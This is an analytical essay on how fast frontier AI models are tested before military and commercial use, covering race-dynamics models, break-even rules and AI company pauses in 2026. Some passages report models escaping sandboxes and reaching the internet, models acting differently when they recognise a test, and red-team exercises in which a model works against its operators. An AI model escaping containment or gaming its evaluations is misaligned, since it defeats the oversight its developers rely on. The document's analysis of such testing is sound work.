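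A proposal designed to protect established companies would probably apply to small developers, let large ones choose their own testers, override stricter state laws and give anyone who complied immunity from lawsuits. A proposal made in good faith would put the heaviest burdens on the companies proposing it and leave the decisions to people they do not control.

Amodei does fairly well on most of these points. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing a federal law that would stop states from going further, and saying that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The delay to Anthropic's own training also counts slightly in his favour, but only slightly, because outsiders cannot tell how much it set the company back.

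The charge fits Amodei's policy on China better. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, no remote access to data centres for Chinese users, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output. All three would hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei justifies the controls by arguing that America can risk slowing down only if China cannot use the time to catch up, so the slowdown depends on the part of his plan that most helps Anthropic.

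TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Anthropic prepared for Congress, under which the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A threshold this high would spare most small developers, which counts against the charge, but it might also rarely stop Anthropic. Evaluators measure what a model can do, so somebody would still have to turn their results into an estimate of damage or casualties, and a company with influence over that estimate would influence how the rule was applied.

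The conflict of interest doesn't settle whether the tests are needed. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous no matter who profits from the rule against releasing it, and Zuckerberg's case for speed serves Meta's interests just as well. Danzig and Scharre made their arguments years earlier, as analysts who weren't selling models. But the conflict does affect who should write the rules and run the tests. Von Thun's answer is public regulation, and he points to the European Union's AI Act, which already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

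### When testing and speed conflict

Several of these writers say that careful testing need not slow anyone down. Plumb and Horowitz called the choice between speed and careful testing a false one, and Kane and Chaudhry say that none of their proposals would delay the Pentagon's lead AI projects. Whether they are right depends on what causes the delays.

If a test team can evaluate four models a month and five arrive, the backlog grows by one model a month. After a year, 12 models are in the queue, and a new arrival waits three months for a test that takes a week. A second team would clear the queue within a few months without shortening any test. When the delay comes from a shortage of testers, test ranges, computers or cleared staff, spending money on more of them gets models fielded sooner.

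Other tests need time that no budget can shorten. A trial in winter weather has to wait for winter. If an uplift study gives its participants six weeks to attempt a task, doubling their number makes the result more reliable but does not make it arrive any sooner. As a simple model, let *S* be the days that testers cannot shorten, *W* the remaining work in tester-days, and *n* the number of testers. The total time is then

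*T* = *S* + *W*/*n*

If *S* is 20 days and *W* is 400 tester-days, ten testers need 60 days and 40 testers need 30. No number of testers can finish in less than 20. Forty testers would just meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline if they found nothing wrong. If they found a serious fault and had to repeat the tests after the repair, even an unlimited staff would need 40 days plus the repair time. The department could still meet the deadline if the company handed over the model a month or two before release, or if commanders at first used it only for work where the fault could do little harm.

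Building the capacity to test also takes time. Kane and Chaudhry would give their project two years to show results, yet they say the department cannot currently staff the one test it must never relax. Taken literally, this means that a new model should stay out of targeting work until the department has the staff. Their promise that nothing will slow down is therefore more convincing once the testers are in place. Scharre placed the benefit further off, calling reliable systems a strength in the long run even if they need more rigorous testing in the near term. Amodei does not claim that his waiting period avoids delay, since its purpose is to slow companies down.

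## How alike the two settings are

The arguments for speed and for testing sound much the same in the military and at AI companies. A critic could object that a missile and a chatbot have too little in common for either side to learn from the other's testing. Seven differences support this objection. Some make rushed testing more dangerous in one setting, while others only change the testers' work.

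### Victims, buyers and missions

A fault that rushed testing misses in a commercial model can do harm in many places on the same day, because the model runs in thousands of organisations at once, whereas a faulty weapon usually harms people near it. But a weapon's failure is more likely to kill, because a model's bad answer generally does no damage until a person or another program acts on it. These differences affect how low the failure rate has to be, but testers in both settings still have to find out what it is.

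Customers who distrust a new chatbot can keep the old one or try a competitor's. Soldiers rarely have that choice, so rushed testing is worse for them unless the department that buys for them is strict. The Department of War can refuse any product that comes without good test results, but in January 2026 it used its buying power to demand speed instead, making delivery of the latest models within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement criterion". In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight told contractors to expect less time for testing and authorisation.

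Even a powerful buyer finds it hard to refuse the best product. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in 2026 but let the National Security Agency keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. One recently departed official said that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

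Testers of a new radar know what it is for because the contract names the target and the range. A general-purpose model has no such contract, so a short test covers a smaller share of its eventual uses. Armed forces cannot rely on commercial benchmarks to cover the rest. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* reports that only about 2% of benchmarking studies on language models concern defence, and most of those are about text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. The figure is rough because it comes from a simple search of one preprint archive.

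Rushed testing is a bigger problem for general-purpose models, whoever uses them, because they have no set mission to be tested against. A military buyer can at least choose one, for example by deciding that a model will only draft supply requests. CSIS suggests testing general-purpose models like junior staff officers, on whether they understand a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. It also suggests uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with military tasks.

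### Law and secrecy

Federal law keeps a major weapon out of full-rate production until its operational test is complete, but a company can change its own safety framework at any time. Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026. It had been willing to delay any model that might pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it promised to do so only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That promise can lapse when a competitor catches up, which is when the temptation to rush is greatest.

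Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Nobody can check that, but relying on voluntary rules does make companies more likely to rush testing. The gap between the two settings is narrower for military software, because Congress has exempted new programmes from the initial operational test and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that are not set by law.

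Armed forces hide a system's weaknesses from enemies, and companies hide theirs from competitors and attackers. Taken separately, the two kinds of secrecy differ only in who still sees the results. Congress receives reports on major weapons, and millions of users discover faults in a public chatbot. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that secrecy is a worse problem when armed forces use commercial models, because corporate secrecy hides how the company built the model and military secrecy hides what it is for. Outsiders then have little chance of noticing that a test was too short or covered the wrong task.

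### Enemies and updates

Rushed testing is more dangerous in military use because an enemy state has more money and patience than the criminals who attack commercial models, and it can save an attack for the day of a battle. The danger increases when military and commercial users share a product, because an enemy can open an account with the AI company and spend weeks finding requests that confuse the model. It cannot easily buy an American radar to practise on. Khlaaf and West also warn that because commercial and military models are not kept apart, an attacker who tampers with a commercial model's training data or parameters may affect the military version.

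The Pentagon still flies aircraft designed in the 1950s, while companies update many of the most powerful models weekly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A good test of an aircraft stays useful for years, but a test of a model may be out of date within a week. If each weekly version needed 30 days of a team's attention, the Pentagon would need five teams to keep up. It could instead freeze one version and test it properly, but it would then be using an older model. Unless testers can automate and repeat their tests, frequent updates make rushed testing worse, because nobody still uses a version by the time it has been thoroughly tested.

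The lack of a mission, the weaker legal protection and the frequent updates are differences between software and hardware more than between armies and companies. They are good reasons not to compare a chatbot with a torpedo, but they give little reason to treat a chatbot in a military headquarters as a different kind of system from the same chatbot in an insurance office.

### Do AI companies' methods lower military standards?

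Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think that borrowing methods across the two settings can do harm. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which is keeping the terms of established safety engineering while loosening their definitions. An official who hears the familiar terms may then approve a system that would have failed under the old definitions.

Khlaaf and West's argument starts from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War, held that experts in a democracy should estimate a technology's risks but not decide how much risk the public must accept. That decision sets a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act to reduce the risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of everyday risks people normally accept.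 Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now both measure the risks of their own models and choose the limits. The companies cite a race with China to justify this, though Starr worked during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

One of their examples is the safety case, which is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The threshold is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. They complain that Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to help set the threshold. They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, but AI companies use the word for probing a model for harmful answers, without reference to any particular use.

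They also want numbers. Engineers of safety-critical systems use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a system may fail when needed. The last column below applies the 3/*n* rule for trials with no failures.

| Safety integrity level | Highest permitted chance of failure | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
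| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Engineers would also study the design, since few can run 30,000 realistic trials, but they know from the table what they have to show. The companies' frameworks are meant to prevent outcomes such as "large-scale catastrophe" but set no maximum probability for one, so no number of trials could establish that a model meets the standard.

Khlaaf and West want governments to bring together legislators, judges and civil society to set thresholds for AI, including how many deaths are acceptable and who is entitled to protection. Under their proposal, armed forces would keep their existing standards, such as the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882, under which engineers eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest. Testers would judge each system in its intended use, as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. They would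 not accept "better than the average human" as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

The best reply is that the old methods don't fit the new systems. As CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) explains, those methods work reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules. They can search the code for bugs like the timing error in a Patriot battery's software that let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. But a large neural network consists of up to trillions of numbers learned in training, and engineers can't trace a wrong answer to a line of code. Applying the old standards strictly would therefore either exclude frontier models or leave testers to observe how the models behave, which is what the companies' evaluations do.

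Those evaluations also check whether a model deceives people or helps with deliberate misuse, which a test of its reliability in one job may not reveal. Khlaaf and West dismissed many worries about models acting on their own as speculation. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

They could answer that a model nobody can verify should not help choose targets. That argument is persuasive for targeting but much less so for filling in travel forms. Their remedy is also slow, since they accept that agreeing on thresholds can take years or decades, and armed forces already use these models. In the meantime, a military tester can add a company's test for deception while still requiring the system to work in the rain, and standards fall only if the company's test replaces the military one.

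They say this has already begun. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence, and it chose general capability evaluations over traditional safety methods. Kane and Chaudhry's finding that the Pentagon relies largely on sellers' benchmarks is consistent with this account.

### Thirty days, or four

Armies and companies are often testing the same product, while most of the seven differences depend on the products being separate. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. When the Pentagon adopts a model in this way, the company's own tests replace developmental testing, and any fault they miss is still in the model when the Pentagon receives it.

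Commercial AI models can reach the military quickly. In August 2026, an unnamed official said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The official was responding to the charge that the Pentagon is too slow and spoke about integration, so the claim doesn't show how much testing took place.

Four days is not typical. Officials promised in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on the platform. In June, OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both models arrived on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a new version from an existing supplier is presumably much easier than adding a new supplier. ChatGPT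 and Grok had clearance at Impact Level 5, which covers storing and processing sensitive unclassified data, but a chatbot can meet that standard and still give wrong answers.

Suppose a company has tested a model for less than a week, as the Financial Times reported of some OpenAI models in 2025, and the Pentagon then has 30 days. Connecting the model to government systems might take two days. By the AI Security Institute's figures, running automated tests and following up worrying results would take another two to four weeks. That would leave two weeks at most, and possibly no time at all. Two weeks is enough for a small trial with ordinary users, but not for several weeks of full red-teaming, or for fixing a serious fault and starting again. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI does not cover generative models, so testers may also have to spend some of the month deciding what to test.

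The schedule can be met only if the security approval, which can take more than a year, is ready too. The Department of War hopes to avoid most of that wait through reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval. This saves time when both offices use the model in the same way, but it is riskier when their uses differ, for example if the first office used the model to summarise regulations and the second wants to plan an air raid with it.

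People begin to use the model about five weeks after the company starts testing it if the Pentagon takes the full 30 days, and within 11 days if it takes four. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, and Microsoft then needed 18 months to offer it on its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Much of that time probably went into security engineering rather than checking answers, but the public was using GPT-4 during those months and discovered many of its faults before it reached classified work. Under the 30-day rule, the military gives up most of this evidence from public use.

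The Department of War wants the latest models "across all echelons" and sets the same deadline for every use. Thirty days may be plenty for a tool that drafts travel forms, and four may be enough if staff check the forms. A separate deadline for each job would keep most of the speed, because office work could begin at once while testers spent longer on anything close to the use of force.

### What a company's alignment tests leave out

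More time would not help much if the tests measured the wrong things. Companies have often tried to align their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but CNAS points out that military work regularly requires the opposite. A military model may have to withhold information from someone without clearance, deceive an enemy or support an attack.

A company might test whether its model answers frankly when users ask what it knows. In a military headquarters, the model should tell the commander a convoy's route but refuse to tell a visiting contractor. It might also have to write a false radio message to mislead the enemy without ever misleading its own side. A model could do very well on the company's test and still fail in the headquarters, because the right behaviour there depends on who is asking and what they are authorised to know. CNAS notes that developers have begun to write specifications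 that rank whose instructions count, but it considers this harder than teaching a model to be honest with everyone.

In war, models also face conditions unlike those they were trained in. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to cross an obstacle course and collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, but in training the two looked the same. Peacetime testers can easily miss such a fault, and an enemy has every reason to look for it. A more capable model would not necessarily do better, since a targeting system that has learned the wrong goal may become better at finding the wrong targets.

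The evidence on model misbehaviour comes mostly from laboratory experiments and commercial products. CNAS concedes that some of the most alarming experiments used contrived scenarios, that misbehaviour has so far been milder in real use, and that researchers have done little work on whether a military setting makes it more likely. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A model's good result on a company's alignment tests is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a military headquarters, which is a reason to test it there before relying on it.

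CNAS recommends building test environments that closely imitate military networks. It also recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model that has access to email or code and works against its own operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it. Building all this would take more than 30 days, but testers could then reuse it for each new model, and a month might be enough for a useful test.

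### Who judges whether a model is reliable

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could use Claude for. Both called the model unreliable, for opposite reasons.

Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", one of them over reliability. It said that today's frontier models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians (quoted in Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude its products. The department worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Its evidence included a case in which Claude had declined to answer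 researchers' questions at one agency.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning. The judges had to decide whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, not whether Claude was reliable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that they counted the refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them. They also considered it important that Anthropic had trained the model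 and could in theory update it, which is true of almost any AI supplier.

Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon is partly fair, because a manufacturer should not make the final decision on how an army fights. But a manufacturer's warning that its product is unreliable is also evidence, and a buyer needs a way to check it. The Pentagon can overrule a cautious missile maker because military testers have fired the missile themselves. It has much less independent evidence about frontier models. A trial could have given Claude several hundred realistic tasks in which it should act and several hundred in which it should refuse, and counted both kinds of mistake. Both sides would have learned how serious their worries were, though officials would still have had to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept.

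In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". If they are right, companies will also have a reason not to disclose their models' weaknesses, and a department that has only 30 days to test a model especially needs that information.

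## Does rivalry force shorter tests, and what does waiting cost?

Hegseth and the AI companies both say a rival's progress leaves them less time to test. Whether they are right depends on what they lose with each week of delay and how much harm a week of testing would prevent.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how a race affects safety. The model describes teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI, but Armstrong and his coauthors thought it would suit any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

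### Teams that trade safety for speed

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise works.

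A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and avoids disaster, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

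Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *μ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9 and a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. But it also takes on an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety.

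The other team makes the same calculation and the same cut, which cancels the first team's advantage. Both keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss from another cut would both be 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%, and each team is as likely to win as it was at the start.

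With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
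|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostile teams are always safer, because they have less to gain by beating each other. Extra teams usually add danger. With five teams, each has only a 20% chance of winning, so it will probably never face the consequences of its own weak precautions, but a small cut in precautions still improves its chances as much as it would with two teams. Extra teams can reduce danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

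Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. When all teams know each other's strength as well as their own, the strongest team always wins, but it has to set its safety level at its lead divided by *e* to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If *e* is 1, a team 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a team 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Anthropic follows much the same logic in its policy of February 2026, where it promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead.

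### Where companies and armies depart from the model

The model has one finish line, one winner and a disaster that ruins everyone. For ordinary product releases, the first two assumptions fit AI companies badly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. He expected it to recover because its next model, Opus 5.5, was again the best available. A company that loses one round still has customers and can win the next, so its *e* is well below 1.

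A finish line could appear if AI takes over AI research. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, points out that today, if OpenAI pauses for a month, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the research, it might do several months' worth during that pause and keep getting faster. The paused company might then never catch up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic plans its business around reaching this point and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The model fits the race to automate AI research much better than it fits the monthly contest for customers.

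The assumption of shared disaster probably makes companies look more careful than they are. A company can survive a disaster that its model causes, because other people bear most of the damage. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, but their method can be extended to it. If the winner in the first example keeps a fifth of its prize after a disaster, the equilibrium safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the winner keeps a third, both teams drop all precautions.

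Enemies at war have an *e* close to 1, and their race can come close to having a single winner, though in peacetime it has no finish line either. But an army's accidents hurt mainly its own side. When a faulty targeting system fires on friendly troops, the enemy benefits. If a rival's accident is worth as much to a team as its own success, the equilibrium in the same example rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. An army therefore has a stronger selfish reason than a company to test before release, even though its race is more hostile. This doesn't hold for nuclear command systems, where one side's accident could destroy both.

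### The break-even rule for one more week

Nobody in charge of a release chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. They decide whether to test for another week. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which that week would lower the probability of a serious failure after release, *H* the harm from such a failure, and *C* the cost of waiting for the week. Waiting is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *H* > *C*

The comparison in the case for releasing sooner covered a whole block of extra testing. Comparing week by week is more useful because Δ*p* usually shrinks. Testers tend to find the common faults early, so the fifth week may prevent much less harm than the first, while the loss from waiting is just as large. A company or a commander should stop testing when the harm another week is likely to prevent no longer outweighs that loss, unless the last week revealed something alarming, which would raise Δ*p* again.

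Delaying a new model by a week costs a company less than a week's revenue, because customers keep paying for the old models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would raise revenue by 10%. Each week of delay would then cost about $130 million in revenue, and less in profit. Suppose also that a week of testing lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point, and that such a failure would do $50 billion of harm. The week of testing would then prevent $500 million of harm on average, so the company should wait.

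But if the company expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would weigh a $50 million benefit from waiting against a $130 million cost, and release the model. The decision depends mainly on how much of *H* the company has to pay, and the break-even amount is $13 billion. The cost of the week matters less to a company this rich. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, about a thousand times the $130 million.

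It makes more sense for an army to count lives. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a new air-defence program would save four soldiers a week in heavy fighting, that a serious fault in it would kill 40, and that another week of testing would lower the chance of that fault by five percentage points. The extra week would save two lives on average, but four soldiers would die because of the delay, so the commander should field the program now.

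In peacetime the answer changes. If the chance that fighting breaks out during the week is one in 1,000, waiting would lose only 0.004 lives on average. The fault would affect people in exercises, where it might kill four people instead of 40, so the testing would save 0.2 lives on average, 50 times as many as the delay would lose. The army's decision depends on *C*, which depends on how soon the commander expects to fight.

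### How much of a lead a week uses up

The best public estimate of the leads among AI companies comes from Dario Amodei, who runs one of the competitors, Anthropic. He said that American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a company's lead over its nearest American rival, but only 12 to 23% of the American lead over China. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind, so the same delay would use up about a third of that lead.

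Amodei gave his figures to show that his own company's delay was substantial, which gave him a reason to make the leads sound short. But he also had a reason to make the lead over China sound long enough to allow for a slowdown. Without independent figures, it is hard to say which way his estimate is biased.

Dividing a delay by a lead also assumes that the rival carries on at the same speed, which is doubtful for China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to distil from and less to steal. If half of Chinese progress depended on American models, a number chosen only for illustration, a six-week American delay would eventually shorten the lead by about three weeks. This doesn't help an American company that waits while the others go on, because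 those companies are its main competitors for customers.

A week's delay probably also means giving up more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times as fast, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic.

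### What one extra week cost Anthropic

In February 2025, Anthropic faced almost exactly the decision that the break-even rule describes. Members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report.

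Amodei called the delay painful, but Infobae mentions no lost customer or investor. A week's delay is worth accepting when the tests have a real chance of changing the decision and the harm would be a biological attack. These tests did not lead to a repair, but nobody knew beforehand how they would turn out, and a bad result would have obliged Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, weaken the model or postpone it further.

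Anthropic waited far longer with Mythos, its model with unusual hacking skill, holding it back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest claim by a company that it lost something specific by being cautious, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, which Amodei gave months afterwards while defending the company's record.

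### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed training rather than extending tests of a finished model, but they still show what a leading company loses when it stops for a while. On August 7, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

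On August 18, OpenAI announced that after the attack on Hugging Face it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. It said it used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28.

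OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, until October 1, and is unusually good evidence of what a pause can achieve. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web's software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the break-even rule, Δ*p* for those 11 days was well above zero, because OpenAI repaired faults that agents could otherwise have used.

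OpenAI's competitors did not pause to match it. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments and suspended some cybersecurity evaluations, but it did so after its own models had escaped from tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

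OpenAI nevertheless had no visible loss from its August pause. The first pause and most of the second fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, which Mowshowitz considered poor by its standards. He attributed the weak growth to customers' dislike of several Claude models, worries about how one of them retained data, and the strength of Astra. The quarter can't show that pausing does no commercial harm, because these other factors affected the results and because any harm from a training pause would come later, when the next models arrive late. It does show that a company can go two weeks without some kinds of training and not lose the market to a rival, and that the quality of the models already on sale can matter more.

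### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic first disclosed in October, in its share prospectus, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, NDTV reports.

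On November 30 Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by then. He said no particular incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to work on safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued.

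Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the news, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close, which forced index funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was a response to Amodei. Anthropic also had new products to sell, because it had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. It still gave up some sales by holding back further general releases of frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

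Amodei and the forecaster Eli Lifland disagree about how large a sacrifice the delay is. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modeled the delay's effect on AI progress and found it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining is delayed, and better methods make up most of the lost time. He expected a much larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on later ones. He estimated that following that rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would postpone it by about two months.

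Lifland's figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they concern capabilities, not sales. They still weaken the claim that Anthropic sacrificed a lot by waiting. If he is roughly right, the company gained six weeks of security work and lost a few days of progress, and other companies could do the same without falling far behind. In that case, the delay is poor evidence that Anthropic would accept one that set it back much further.

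Outsiders can't confirm the delay from dates alone. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The same writer concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so believes there was some delay. Any loss from the delay will become visible only when the next model is late. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but their statement contained no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

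### The missile gap

How much an army risks by waiting depends on what the enemy has, and armies have sometimes been badly wrong about that. In the late 1950s, some American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would field as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union.

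A mistake like this matters in the race model too. A leader that is 0.6 ahead and knows it chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1, far below the 0.5 that two completely ignorant teams would choose. The advice to keep competitors ignorant is therefore risky, because they may start guessing and overestimate their rivals. Scharre's warning about belief in an arms race rests on the same mechanism.

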